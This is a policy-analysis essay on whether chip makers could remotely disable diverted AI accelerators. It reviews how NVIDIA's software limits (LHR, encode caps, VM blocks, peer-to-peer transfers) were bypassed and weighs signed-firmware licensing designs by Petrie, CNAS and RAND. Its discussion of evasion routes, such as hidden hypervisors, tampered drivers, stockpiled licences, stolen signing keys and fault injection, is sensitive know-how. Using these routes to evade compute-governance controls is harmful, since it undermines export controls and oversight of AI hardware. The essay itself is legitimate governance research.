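In a message that Sophos' *Ransomware with a difference* (2022) reproduces, the group threatened to leak a large folder about NVIDIA's hardware unless NVIDIA released an update removing every LHR restriction from all 30-series firmware. It later also demanded that NVIDIA make its drivers open source, with a deadline of 4 March, according to ThreatDown's *Nvidia, the ransomware breach with some plot twists* (2022). NVIDIA kept the limiter in its drivers for another seven months.

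The thieves also offered an LHR unlocker for sale. According to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked*, it was a driver they had compiled without the limiter from the stolen source code, priced first at $10 and then at $1 million. Confirmation from buyers that it worked would have been important, because the group would have had to get past whatever signature check the card made. But the claim came from people trying to extort NVIDIA, and Sophos questioned whether they had an unlocker at all. TechRadar's *Hackers demanding million-dollar prize for leaked Nvidia GPU mining bypass* also calls the tool "alleged".

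The evidence that signing certificates were stolen is firmer. The leak included two certificates that NVIDIA had used to sign Windows software, valid from 2011 to 2014 and from 2015 to 2018, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. Threatpost (2022) reported that criminals soon used them to sign malicious programs, including tools for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers.

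Both certificates had expired years earlier, yet Windows still accepted drivers signed with them. *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* explains that some Windows security mechanisms, including the driver signature check, don't enforce certificate expiry or revocation. Newer installations with certain settings required another kind of certificate. A Microsoft security director pointed administrators to a policy tool that could block the affected drivers, but a security engineer told Threatpost that most Windows users would not be able to use it.

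NVIDIA's certificates had expired, but the software that should have rejected them didn't check the expiry date. Revoked accelerators pose a similar problem.

The certificates were for Windows software, and none of these accounts reports that the group obtained the keys NVIDIA uses to sign GPU firmware. Anyone with a firmware key could sign GSP firmware that lacked a refusal check. A miner could perhaps use the old Windows certificates to get Windows to load a modified driver, but the card might still reject it.

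The break-in didn't take unusual resources. *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, describes Lapsus$ as a loosely organised group that included teenagers and broke into well-defended companies without novel technical exploits. A government that wanted NVIDIA's source code or keys could put in much more effort.

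### Full unlocks and the end of the limiter

In early May 2022, NiceHash announced that its QuickMiner program could run most LHR cards at full speed. Miners only had to install the test version, which applied the unlock automatically. *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* (Mann, 2022) reports that the unlock worked only on Windows and only for Ethereum's algorithm, and that NiceHash didn't explain how it worked. A second mining company, Kryptex, soon announced a similar unlock.

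The expected speeds are NiceHash's figures, though TechPowerUp reports that testers at the Polish site Benchmark.pl confirmed the unlock. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* gives rates for cards without a limiter, which can be compared with NiceHash's figures.

| Card | Never limited | LHR version with NiceHash's unlock |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Ti | 60 MH/s | about 60 MH/s |
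| RTX 3070 | 62 MH/s | about 60 MH/s |
| RTX 3080 (10 GB) | 98 MH/s | about 98 MH/s |

The unlock excluded the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB RTX 3080, which had a third version of the limiter. NiceHash later raised these two cards from about 50% to 90% of their full mining rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022). NVIDIA could evidently make the limiter harder to defeat, but each improvement came with a new set of cards.

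On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't use mining, and the limiter lost its purpose. NVIDIA removed it about a month later in Windows driver 522.25 and Linux driver 520.56.06 (Shilov, *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*, 2022). The release notes didn't mention the change, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022).

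PC Gamer checked the change by mining Ethereum Classic, an offshoot that still used a nearly identical algorithm. An RTX 3080 Ti went from 75 MH/s on an older driver to over 103 on the new one. NVIDIA had sold this model only with the limiter, yet a new driver removed it. The card's firmware may have controlled which drivers the card accepted, but the driver determined whether the card was slowed down. NVIDIA could therefore remove the limiter from every card with a driver update, which made its removal a worthwhile demand for Lapsus$.

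### How much output a limited card kept

These dates make it possible to estimate what LHR cost a determined miner. Suppose someone bought a limited 10 GB RTX 3080 in late May 2021, mined Ethereum without a break until 15 September 2022, and installed each public workaround as soon as it appeared. The card would have run at 50% of its full rate for about 3 months, at 70% for about 9 months and at 100% for about 4 months:

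(3 × 0.5 + 9 × 0.7 + 4 × 1.0) ÷ 16 = 11.8 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.74

The miner kept about 74% of the card's full output, or an average of 72 MH/s from a card capable of 98. The miner probably kept a smaller share of the earnings, because full speed came back when mining paid poorly. According to PC Gamer, falling cryptocurrency prices had made it increasingly hard to profit for much of 2022. If mining had earned nothing in the last 4 months, the miner would have kept 7.8 ÷ 12, or 65%, of the possible earnings. But a miner who used the spare capacity to mine a second currency would have earned more than calculated here.

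The owner of a single early RTX 3060 did much better. That card ran at half speed for 18 days, then at full speed for the next 18 months with driver 470.05 and a display connected. Over the whole period, it averaged about 98% of full speed.

With a refusal check, a chip either starts or doesn't, so owners couldn't have recovered 70% of its speed first and the rest later. Output would therefore have differed even if owners had defeated the check on the same dates. If the revised cards had refused to run until the full unlock in May 2022, they would have been idle for 12 of the 16 months and delivered 25% of their possible output. An early RTX 3060 would have been idle for 18 days.

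### Which failures a refusal check would share

LHR failed in several ways, some of which involved recognising mining. A refusal check is easier because it only needs to compare the chip's identity with a list or a licence.

**Evading recognition.** A miner could avoid some or all of the slowdown by changing how a program used the card or by mining a different currency. The owner of a revoked H100 can't do the same, because the chip's serial number and fused key stay the same whatever it runs. NVIDIA also had to avoid slowing down games by mistake, while an identity check can refuse every workload on a revoked chip. The 70% workarounds are therefore poor evidence against a refusal check, since the owner would have to attack the check itself.

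**Errors by the vendor.** The release of driver 470.05 is a more serious warning. NVIDIA's developers evidently had code to turn off the limiter during their own work, and that code ended up in a signed public driver. Developers of a refusal check would probably want similar code, so that a mistake in the revocation list didn't stop their test machines. If NVIDIA accidentally signed and released a driver with the check turned off, owners of revoked chips could keep copies. This would be worse than the 470.05 mistake, because 470.05 left some of the mining checks working, while a driver that skipped the identity check would start every revoked chip that accepted it.

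NVIDIA could reduce this risk by making test versions run only on particular test chips. It could also give them an expiry date, which 470.05 did not have. The expiry date would have to rely on a clock inside the chip, since the owner can set the computer's clock back.

The problem of old driver versions that still work carries over most directly to AI accelerators, and it is worse for the H100 than it was for the RTX 3060. When the RTX 3060 went on sale, every driver for it contained the limiter, and NVIDIA later created an exception, 470.05, by mistake. The H100 went on sale without a refusal check, so any of its early drivers would let a revoked card keep running, just as 470.05 let miners avoid the limiter.

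The revised GeForce cards show that NVIDIA can make a card require a minimum driver version, but the owner of an existing H100 would have to install such a rule. GeForce owners sometimes updated the BIOS on their cards when they got something in return. According to Wccftech, owners of existing RTX 30 cards had to do so to use Resizable BAR, which gives the processor access to more of the card's memory at once.

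**Stolen keys and source code.** The leaked certificates harmed Windows users, but there is no sign that anyone used them to defeat LHR. The stolen source code may matter more because, according to SemiAnalysis, it included drivers for data-centre and AI GPUs. A similar theft would remove the secrecy that a check in libcuda relies on, but a check in signed firmware could still work if the signing key stayed safe.

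### Whether the signatures held

This history is evidence, though not proof, that owners will defeat any software limit if they have enough to gain. Every version of LHR lost most or all of its effect within about a year and a half. Those who defeated it included small software companies that earned their money from miners, and once one of them had a method, any owner could download it. The first driver without the limit worked on an unmodified card, despite the talk of a secure handshake.

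LHR kept limited cards mining at half speed for about three months, and Shilov thinks it "somewhat limited the appeal" of GeForce cards to miners. That may have been enough for NVIDIA, which wanted to influence what miners bought during a boom. Such a short-lived effect would be much less useful to an authority that wants a diverted chip to stay off for years.

A defender of signed firmware could answer that none of the confirmed failures involved breaking a signature. NVIDIA signed driver 470.05 itself, so a signature check would correctly accept it. The 70% workarounds changed the mining programs, which ran with NVIDIA's own drivers. The stolen certificates were old ones for Windows. HardwareLuxx found that the one early method that seemed to involve a modified driver relied on NVIDIA's own release.

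This answer holds for everything up to the spring of 2022, but the full unlock is harder to classify because NiceHash kept its method secret. The unlock came about ten weeks after the theft, so the leaked source code could have helped, although no published evidence connects the two. NiceHash doesn't seem to have gotten a forged driver past the card's checks. The unlock came inside a mining program and worked for only one algorithm, whereas a driver without the limiter would have restored full speed for every program running on it.

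Another clue comes from software for mining a currency called Ergo, which Shilov says had a built-in LHR unlocker that needed administrator rights on Windows and the equivalent on Linux. A program with those rights can interfere with a running driver after any check of its signature. If QuickMiner did this, the driver's signature was intact but no longer protected the code that enforced the limit. The same method could then defeat a refusal check in the kernel module or libcuda, because the owner of an H100 server has administrator rights too. It would be less likely to work against the GSP firmware, which NVIDIA claims the hardware protects against changes after loading.

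Miners had little reason to attack the signatures while they had easier ways to recover their mining speed. Even if no signature was broken, LHR therefore provides almost no evidence about how long it would take to break signed GSP firmware if an owner had no easier way around a refusal check.

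## Other limits Nvidia has enforced in software

NVIDIA has often used software to withhold features that its chips could provide, mostly so that cheap GeForce cards wouldn't replace its professional products. Owners bypassed its limits on video encoding, virtual machines and direct transfers between cards. NVIDIA's licensing system for shared GPUs, in commercial use for more than ten years, is the closest working precedent for an expiring licence on an accelerator.

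### The cap on video encodes

GeForce cards contain a circuit called NVENC that compresses video. NVIDIA capped the number of videos a GeForce card could compress at once, while its Quadro workstation cards had practically no limit, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Silently Increases GeForce NVENC Concurrent Sessions Limit to 3* (2020). Someone who wanted to stream video from a home server to many devices therefore had a reason to pay for a Quadro.

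The driver enforced the cap. Techgage noted in 2020 that driver hacks had already unlocked extra streams on GeForce cards, so the cap only restrained owners who didn't modify the driver. It's unclear how long the cap had existed before somebody removed it.

NVIDIA raised the cap from two simultaneous encodes to three in June 2020 and to five in March 2023, but did not remove it in this period. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Unlocks More Video Encoding Capabilities On Its GeForce GPUs* (2023) reports that the second increase covered cards as old as the Maxwell generation from 2014. TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce users can now encode more simultaneous streams* suggests that it arrived unannounced in driver 531.41. If a driver update could raise the limit on cards that old, their hardware could already handle more encodes than the cap allowed.

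NVIDIA also limits video encoding in a way that the 2023 change didn't affect. The largest Ada chip has three encoders. All three work on the RTX 6000 Ada and L40 professional cards, but only two are active on the GeForce RTX 4090, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Lifts Some Video Encoding Limitations from Consumer GPUs*. If NVIDIA disables the third encoder with fuses in the chip, as chipmakers commonly do, no driver can turn it back on, but NVIDIA can only set such a limit while it still has the chip.

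### GeForce cards in virtual machines

A hypervisor is software that runs simulated computers, called virtual machines, on a real one. With a technique called passthrough, it gives one virtual machine direct use of a whole GPU. Before driver 465.89, NVIDIA supported passthrough only on Quadro cards, although GeForce chips could do it too, as StorageReview's *NVIDIA Enables Beta Support For Virtualization On GeForce GPUs* explains. If the driver detected a GeForce card in a virtual machine, it would not start the card.

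This was a real refusal check, but the driver relied on information from the hypervisor, which the owner controlled. Users configured the hypervisor to hide itself from the driver. Unraid, which sells an operating system for home servers, had supported GeForce passthrough for some time without NVIDIA's backing. In *NVIDIA Adds Official Support for Virtualizing GeForce GPUs* (2021), Unraid welcomed the end of the worry that a future driver might break the feature. That worry seems to have been the block's main remaining effect.

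NVIDIA dropped the block on 30 March 2021. When a user on a passthrough mailing list asked how this differed from what they had already been doing, Kozicki (2021), in *NVIDIA has enabled GPU passthrough beta support for a Windows virtual machine*, answered that NVIDIA had made a commitment and that users no longer had to hide the hypervisor. NVIDIA still limited each GeForce card to one virtual machine, and customers who wanted to share a GPU among several needed a professional card, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Officially Enables GPU Passthrough On GeForce Graphics Cards*.

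A refusal check in the driver would have the same weakness, because the owner of the eight H100s could also run the driver in a virtual machine and control much of the information it gets.

### Direct transfers between RTX 4090s

NVIDIA disabled peer-to-peer transfers on the RTX 4090, its top gaming card of 2022. These transfers let one GPU read or write another's memory directly. Without them, GPUs that share the work of running or training a model have to exchange data through the computer's main memory, which is usually slower.

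NVIDIA's early drivers for the card seem to have handled this badly. In the forum thread *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box*, one user's computer hung or gave errors when it ran a language model across several RTX 4090s, while a similar machine with RTX 3090s ran the same code without trouble. Another user replied that the latest drivers correctly reported the feature as disabled.

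In April 2024, about 18 months after the RTX 4090 went on sale, the developers of the tinygrad framework published a modified version of NVIDIA's open kernel module that made the transfers work. The user who had replied in the thread switched to it, and others soon tried it on older cards. On 14 April, sheepymeh (2024) wrote in *Low performance when running over NVLink* that it seemed to work well on RTX 3090s, apart from slow transfers over NVLink, NVIDIA's dedicated connection between GPUs.

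The 18 months are a poor measure of how hard this was. NVIDIA had published the module's source code before the RTX 4090 was released, and perhaps nobody with the right skills tried earlier.

Developers have also modified the module for the RTX 5090, a Blackwell-generation card. The forum post *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2* describes a test on a computer with two of these cards, running a program that serves language models. The tester used the modified module in every run and changed only whether the cards could transfer data directly. Direct transfers improved the result by about 2.7% on average, but the tester ran each setting only once, so some or all of the difference could be noise.

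Signed firmware doesn't protect a check that NVIDIA leaves on the host. The RTX 5090, like all Blackwell GPUs, needs NVIDIA's signed GSP firmware, yet the developers restored the transfers by changing only the module on the host. Either NVIDIA had put the limit only in that module, or the firmware didn't block the route they used.

### A licence that expires: vGPU

NVIDIA's virtual GPU (vGPU) software lets several virtual machines share one GPU. Companies use it to give employees remote desktops and workstations, each of which needs a licence. The licensing scheme dates back to at least September 2015, according to the change history in NVIDIA's *GRID Licensing User Guide*. In that guide, a virtual machine already borrows a licence over the network when it starts and returns it when it shuts down.

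NVIDIA describes the current system, which works as follows:

1. The company buys licences and assigns them to a licence server in NVIDIA's online portal.
2. NVIDIA hosts the server, or the company runs it in its own data centre. A server in the company's data centre has no connection to NVIDIA, so an administrator downloads a file of licences from the portal and loads it by hand.
3. The administrator copies a small file to each virtual machine so that it can find and use the server.
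4. When the virtual machine starts, it leases a licence from the server's pool. It renews the lease while it runs.

The default license lease lasts one day, according to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, and an administrator can set it to anything from 10 minutes to 7 days. A virtual machine must contact the license server when it starts, but with the default lease it can then run for up to a day without further contact.

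A machine that fails to get a licence loses performance in stages:

| Time since start without a licence | Graphics | CUDA |
|---|---|---|
| First 20 minutes | Full speed | Full speed |
| 20 minutes to 24 hours | At most 15 frames per second | Reduced performance |
| After 24 hours | At most 3 frames per second, and some programs fail | Every call fails |

Full function returns once the machine gets a licence, although some programs may need a restart. For someone training a model, the last stage is effectively a refusal to run. NVIDIA therefore already ships code that makes CUDA stop working when a licence is missing, and business customers have accepted it.

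The stages are lenient in ways that would weaken a refusal check. The timer starts when the virtual machine does, so each restart allows another 20 minutes at full speed, and some computing remains possible for the rest of the day. An authority would want a shorter grace period, or one that the chip counted across restarts. But the grace period also lets employees keep working when a licence server breaks down. To reduce the risk of interruption, NVIDIA lets customers run up to nine servers as backups for one another and offers email alerts before licences expire.

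#### Offline use

Offline licences are the part of this scheme furthest from what an authority would need. According to NVIDIA, since version 3.4 of the licensing system, the file that an administrator loads onto a company's own server has been valid for three years from download. If NVIDIA decided to cut off a customer the day after such a download, the server could keep issuing one-day leases for almost three years, because it never has to contact NVIDIA. Short leases therefore allow quick revocation only if the authority controls the server that renews them.

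The three-year limit tightened the rules, a change NVIDIA calls a security policy enhancement. To get customers to adopt it, NVIDIA made version 18 of the vGPU software require the newer licence server. Customers who stayed on version 17 presumably didn't have to upgrade their servers.

NVIDIA also issues licence files for single machines that have no network connection. Each file is tied to the machine's MAC address, the number that identifies its network adapter. Software on the host can set this address, so it is much weaker evidence of identity than a key in the chip's fuses. NVIDIA's licence servers normally use the MAC address to recognise a virtual machine, and they count licences per machine or user. They don't need to identify the physical GPU doing the work, so the system as it stands could not revoke a particular H100.

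#### Clocks and restored copies

According to NVIDIA's *NLS client fails to acquire a license*, its system refuses a licence if the clocks of the virtual machine and the licence server differ by more than 10 minutes, as a defence against winding back the clock. The rule also blocks lawful customers whose computers fail to adjust for daylight saving time. It is less useful when a customer runs the licence server, because the customer then controls both clocks. A licence measured in the chip's own clock cycles, like Petrie's, avoids this problem.

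NVIDIA also guards against old copies of the licence server. If an administrator restores an earlier snapshot after a failed upgrade, the server detects the change and stops producing the files that new virtual machines need. The administrator has to get a reset token from NVIDIA's portal to continue. This gives NVIDIA some control over a server it can't reach, though the warning NVIDIA reproduces mentions only the files for new machines, not the leases of existing ones.

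#### Why the scheme has lasted

The scheme causes some trouble for paying customers. If virtual machines don't shut down cleanly, their licences can stay checked out for seven days, leaving none for other machines, according to NVIDIA (2025). NVIDIA also lists known faults that make licensing fail after a driver upgrade on Linux or prevent a machine behind a proxy server from getting a licence. Similar faults in a check for revoked accelerators would stop lawful ones from running.

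People outside NVIDIA have written unofficial licence servers. NVIDIA publishes no figures on unlicensed use, so it is hard to tell how much revenue it loses. The scheme has probably lasted because its customers, unlike the owner of eight diverted H100s, have support contracts to lose. A company that provides desktops for thousands of employees wants NVIDIA's support and new releases, and it could face a claim for breach of contract if it cheated.

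That owner doesn't need vGPU software either. It is for sharing a GPU among virtual machines and for professional graphics, and NVIDIA's ordinary data-centre driver runs CUDA on a whole H100 without contacting a licence server. NVIDIA's experience with vGPU is good evidence that it could operate licences at scale, but little evidence of whether an unwilling owner would install software that requires a licence.

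### Limits that rest on contract alone

NVIDIA doesn't enforce all its vGPU licences with software. It lists several uses as "EULA only", meaning that only the end-user licence agreement requires payment. One is running ordinary office applications on a whole GPU that a hypervisor has passed to a virtual machine. For these uses, the driver's nvidia-smi tool reports that the product is licensed even though no machine has borrowed a licence. Some products with software enforcement also rely partly on trust, because each person sharing a virtual machine for remote applications needs a licence but the software checks for only one.

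Two better-known restrictions are also licence terms that no code enforces. Since late 2017, the licence for NVIDIA's GeForce drivers has prohibited their use in data centres, except for blockchain processing, but the driver doesn't check whether it is running in one. The CUDA licence forbids reverse-engineering the output of NVIDIA's development tools to translate it for another maker's hardware. This clause appears to target translation layers such as ZLUDA.

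There is little public evidence that NVIDIA has enforced either clause, and no well-known lawsuit has been brought under them. NVIDIA may have enforced them privately, through letters or its power to choose whom it supplies. That pressure can work on a cloud company that buys thousands of GPUs a year and wants more, but it would hardly matter to a buyer that has already evaded export controls and gets its chips through intermediaries.

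### Do limits in the chip last longer?

The table lists these cases alongside LHR and NVIDIA's requirement that the firmware controlling clock speed be signed, which hindered the developers of the open-source driver Nouveau.

| Limit | Where NVIDIA enforced it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous encodes on GeForce | Driver on the host | Driver hacks got round it by 2020, and NVIDIA raised it twice |
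| GeForce in virtual machines | Driver on the host | Owners hid the hypervisor, and NVIDIA dropped the block in 2021 |
| Peer-to-peer transfers on the RTX 4090 | Kernel module on the host | A modified module restored them in April 2024 |
| vGPU licensing | Driver and licence server | In commercial use since at least 2015 |
| LHR mining limiter | Driver, with the card checking which drivers it accepted | Most cards reached full speed by May 2022, and NVIDIA removed it that October |
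| Clock control in Nouveau | Signed firmware | Outside developers never replaced the firmware, and NVIDIA later supplied it |
| Third encoder on the RTX 4090 | Inactive in the chip | Still inactive after the 2023 change |
| GeForce and CUDA licence clauses | Contract | Little public evidence of enforcement |

The table weakly supports the idea that limits enforced on the host get bypassed while limits enforced in the chip last, because only two rows concern a limit that clearly depended on the chip. One is the third encoder, which NVIDIA left inactive, so it provides little evidence about firmware that has to check whether it may run. The other is Nouveau, whose developers wanted a driver that Linux distributions could legally ship, which is a narrower goal than bypassing the limit by any means.

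It's also hard to show that owners quickly get round limits enforced on the host. For the encode cap and the virtual-machine block, the reports don't give dates for when the limit began or when somebody first got round it. vGPU licensing has been commercially useful for over a decade, even though it runs largely on the customer's computers. A more defensible conclusion is that a limit on the host works for as long as most owners prefer to comply. Owners who didn't want to comply with the encoding, virtual-machine and peer-to-peer limits could get round them without anything that only NVIDIA could provide, such as a signature.

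Public reports make software limits look weaker than they are, because the press covers workarounds for popular graphics cards but not limits that nobody has broken. If NVIDIA had 20 working restrictions in its firmware and 5 broken ones in its drivers, a search for reports would mostly find the 5.

Secrecy could distort the record in the opposite direction. Hobbyists publish their methods, partly for the credit, but a company that had bypassed NVIDIA's signature checks to run diverted accelerators would want to keep its method secret. That case would be missing from the table, so signed firmware would look stronger than it is.

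Hobbyists also had much less to gain than a state-backed buyer would. The owner of two RTX 5090s gained perhaps 2.7% in speed from the modified module. A working refusal check would completely disable a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a state-backed buyer might have thousands of them. It could hire specialists, buy chips to destroy in experiments and spend years on the problem. Such a buyer would therefore very likely repeat the hobbyists' success against host software, and their failure to break a signature is only weak evidence that it would fail too.

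NVIDIA also had less at stake, because its limits protected the prices of professional cards and it could afford to lose some sales to people who modified a driver. It relaxed the encode cap and dropped the virtual-machine block voluntarily. If a law required NVIDIA to keep revoked accelerators from running, the company would have reason to move its checks into signed firmware and close gaps it used to tolerate.

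## Design studies of refusal in signed firmware

Only NVIDIA can add a refusal check to its signed firmware, so most of the evidence about how such a check would work comes from designs on paper. The most detailed is Petrie's 2024 proposal for licensing chips through a firmware update, which builds on two reports from January 2024. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed "operating licences" that a chip's owner must keep renewing. Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed a similar scheme called offline licensing, in which the chip checks the licence itself and so doesn't need a network connection.

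All three are proposals. Petrie calls his design a "somewhat opinionated best guess" and reports no test on a real chip.

### Petrie's licence and the chip's response

A licence in Petrie's design is a small file that lists the chip it is for, the number of clock cycles the chip may run, and a licence number. The regulator signs the file with a private key. The firmware contains the matching public key, and the manufacturer's signature on the firmware stops the owner from substituting a different key. The design therefore relies on both the regulator's and the manufacturer's signing keys.

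Once the chip has completed its secure boot, the firmware works as follows:

1. It looks in the chip's memory for an unused licence. The licence must name this chip, have a higher number than any licence the chip has already used, grant a sensible allowance and carry the regulator's valid signature.
2. If it finds no such licence, it reports an error, asks for one and refuses all computation.
3. If it finds one, it records the licence number in secure memory and adds the allowance to a meter. The chip then works normally.
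4. The meter counts down as the clock runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and the firmware returns to the first step.

Petrie chose clock cycles because all AI chips can count them and they correspond closely to time in use. Chips also tend to have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them to detect tampering. According to O'Gara and colleagues, Kulp's group considered other measures, including energy, multiplications and data moved to memory. These measures could help an authority restrict particular kinds of work, but revocation only has to stop the whole chip.

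Petrie's chip stops completely when its licence runs out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the RAND scheme, in which the GPU instead falls back to 1% of its computing performance. A lawful owner who missed a renewal would still have a working but very slow machine. The eight diverted H100s would together do less than a tenth of the work of one normal chip, but 10,000 revoked chips would still do the work of 100 normal ones.

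Petrie lists the hardware features that the design needs and rates their importance:

| Hardware feature | Purpose | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | Keeps out altered firmware and old firmware without the check | High |
| Lasting memory that an attacker can't easily change | Stores the chip's identity and a record of used licences | High, unless the chip requests a new licence at every start |
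| Attestation of the firmware counter and licence use | Shows the regulator that old firmware no longer runs and the owner isn't saving up licences | Medium |
| Several usage meters | Makes tampering with one of them detectable | Medium |
| Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing | Reveals a physical attack or destroys the chip in response | Medium |

Petrie infers from NVIDIA's product brief that the H100 has both features he rates as highly important. But the brief covers only the ROM on the card. The meter must keep counting after start-up, so part of the design might have to run in the GSP firmware, which may lack rollback protection.

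Petrie estimates that developers could build a firmware-only proof of concept in 3 months and a more robust version in 6. He thinks that, in the best case, both new chips and chips already sold could have the firmware within a year. He expects the firmware to be simpler to build than NVIDIA's mining limiter because it doesn't have to recognise what the chip is computing. He acknowledges that these are rough estimates made without access to the chips' internal designs.

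### How many licences a chip can remember

A chip has to record which licences it has used, or its owner could reuse them. Ordinary flash memory isn't secure enough for this record, because the owner could copy its contents before using a licence and restore the copy afterwards. Signing the record doesn't prevent this, since the restored copy also has a valid signature.

Petrie suggests using spare eFuse bits, which are tiny fuses in the chip that can change only once. He guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of them left. In the simplest arrangement, each licence uses up one bit. At an assumed 1.75 GHz, Petrie's example licence lasts about 6.6 days, so 100 spare bits would be enough for about 661 days of continuous running. To last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days. The number of spare bits therefore limits how quickly an authority can stop a chip:

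| Spare fuse bits | Length of each licence for a five-year life |
|---|---|
| 30 | 61 days |
| 100 | 18 days |
| 300 | 6 days |

If an authority revoked a chip just after the chip started a new licence, it would have to wait that long for the chip to stop. With 30 spare bits, the wait could be two months.

Restarts use up the bits faster, because a chip in Petrie's design loses the rest of its current licence when it powers off. Suppose a data centre uses 18-day licences and turns its servers off for maintenance every 30 days. Each chip uses two licences between shutdowns, one that runs out after 18 days and another that the shutdown cuts short 12 days later. That comes to about 120 licences in five years, more than 100 bits allow. With weekly shutdowns, the chip would need about 260 licences, however long each one was. A chip in lawful use that ran out of bits could never accept another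 licence.

Petrie's alternative doesn't require the chip to keep a record of old licences. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing random data, which the owner sends to the regulator. The chip accepts only a signed reply to that request, so an old reply is useless. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) makes this the main method in a later hardware design. However, owners can't store licences in advance. After a power cut, staff at a data centre with no network connection would have to carry requests out for every chip and bring the replies back before work could resume.

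### The size and errors of a deny-list

Signed firmware could also contain a deny-list of revoked chips. If the manufacturer shortened each chip's identity to 64 bits, a list of 100,000 chips would take 800 kB, or about 2% of the 39 MB GSP firmware file from 2022. Shortening the identities could make a lawful chip match a revoked one, but if the shortened identities are effectively random, the chance of even one such match among 10 million lawful chips is about 1 in 18 million.

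A compressed filter would take less space but make more mistakes. One common type, a Bloom filter, is a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each revoked chip, a formula turns its identity into 20 positions in the row, and the manufacturer sets those bits to 1. The firmware calculates the same 20 positions for the chip it is running on and refuses to start if all 20 bits are 1.

A filter for 100,000 revoked chips needs about 2.9 million bits, or 360 kB, if half the bits are to stay 0. It always detects a revoked chip, but a lawful chip's 20 positions can also all be 1 by coincidence, with a probability of (1/2)<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. The filter would wrongly refuse about 10 out of 10 million lawful chips.

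The manufacturer could test the identity of every chip it has made against the filter and add any wrongly flagged as revoked to a list of exceptions. But the filter saves only 440 kB, so it would be simpler to include the full list of revoked chips.

A deny-list in firmware is only as recent as the firmware. CNAS proposes a hardware security module that would stop a chip from running unless its firmware was valid and up to date, which would also force owners to accept newer deny-lists. But a chip with no network connection can't detect that a newer release exists, so a deny-list can stop an owner who stays offline only if the chip's current firmware, or a licence it needs to run, expires.

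### Old firmware, copied licences and stockpiles

Petrie proposes rollback protection to deal with old firmware. The manufacturer would raise the rollback counter on new chips in the factory and ask owners of existing chips to raise it when they install the licensing firmware. The regulator would then want an attestation report confirming the change. Petrie isn't sure that current reports include the counter's value, but hopes manufacturers could add it.

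This only works on a chip whose owner has installed the new firmware at least once. A single later release signed without the check, like driver 470.05, could undo it.

To stop an owner from using one licence on many chips, the firmware compares the identity in the licence with the chip's own. This only works if the owner can't change the chip's identity. The H100's fused key could provide such an identity, if the firmware can use it.

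Saving up licences is harder to prevent because the example licence has no calendar expiry date, so an owner who expected trouble could keep unused ones for later. Petrie suggests that the regulator should issue more licences only after attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. This limits the stockpile but doesn't eliminate it, because lawful owners need a few spare licences to avoid interruptions. If each of the eight H100s had four unused 18-day licences when it disappeared, it could run for another 72 days.

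The attestation report can also be trusted only if the private key that signs it stays secret. An owner who extracted the key could falsely report that the chip had used its licences and ask for more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes, in discussing location checks, that it is unclear whether current chips can protect such a key from physical attack.

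Petrie offers less against attacks on the meter and the halt. The chip could discard the rest of its allowance if readings from several meters disagree. Developers could make the usage check hard to avoid by linking it to an operation that the chip must perform often. He gives no specific defence against an owner who disables the halt, because that would depend on how the manufacturer built it.

If the setting that turns off NVIDIA's GSP firmware works on the H100, it could bypass both the meter and the halt.

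### Protecting the signing keys

Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could make valid licences for every chip in the scheme. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of an approved group, such as two-thirds. If each licence needed signatures from any two of three regulators, a thief would have to steal two keys, and lawful chips would keep running even after one regulator lost its key.

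Petrie's 2025 paper adds that regulators should keep the keys in hardware security modules, devices that store keys and sign with them securely. It also recommends separate keys for different batches of chips. If each key covered 10,000 chips, a thief who got one couldn't unlock chips in other batches. Regulators would need backups in several places, because destroying every copy of a key would permanently disable the chips that depend on it.

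If the regulator's private key is stolen, recovery depends on where the chip stores the matching public key. The 2024 design stores it in the firmware, so an update could replace it, though an owner with the stolen private key would have no reason to install that update. The 2025 design builds the public key into the chip's circuits, where nobody can replace it.

Dividing the regulator's key among several parties does not protect the manufacturer's firmware key. A thief with the manufacturer's key could sign firmware that has no licence check. Petrie notes that an attacker could also get an employee of the manufacturer to introduce a backdoor. Rohlf (2024), in a critique of the CNAS and RAND proposals, thinks we should assume that states will target the source code and the devices of the engineers who write it. In 2022, Lapsus$, a much weaker attacker than a state, stole source code from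 NVIDIA.

Control of the licence key is also a political question. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, argues that whoever holds this key is in effect the governing authority. It suggests that the key could be held by a regulator, an escrow agent or several stakeholders jointly. Ansari considers politics the main objection to remote disablement, because many states would not accept one party having that power over their chips. With 18-day licences, a lawful data centre abroad would need that party's approval about 20 times a year for every chip.

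### Do physical attacks scale to thousands of chips?

Petrie concedes that the firmware design is vulnerable to physical attack. For example, an attacker might make a chip skip a check by disturbing its power supply at exactly the right moment, or alter its circuits with a focused ion beam. He argues that such attacks may need expensive equipment and could be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

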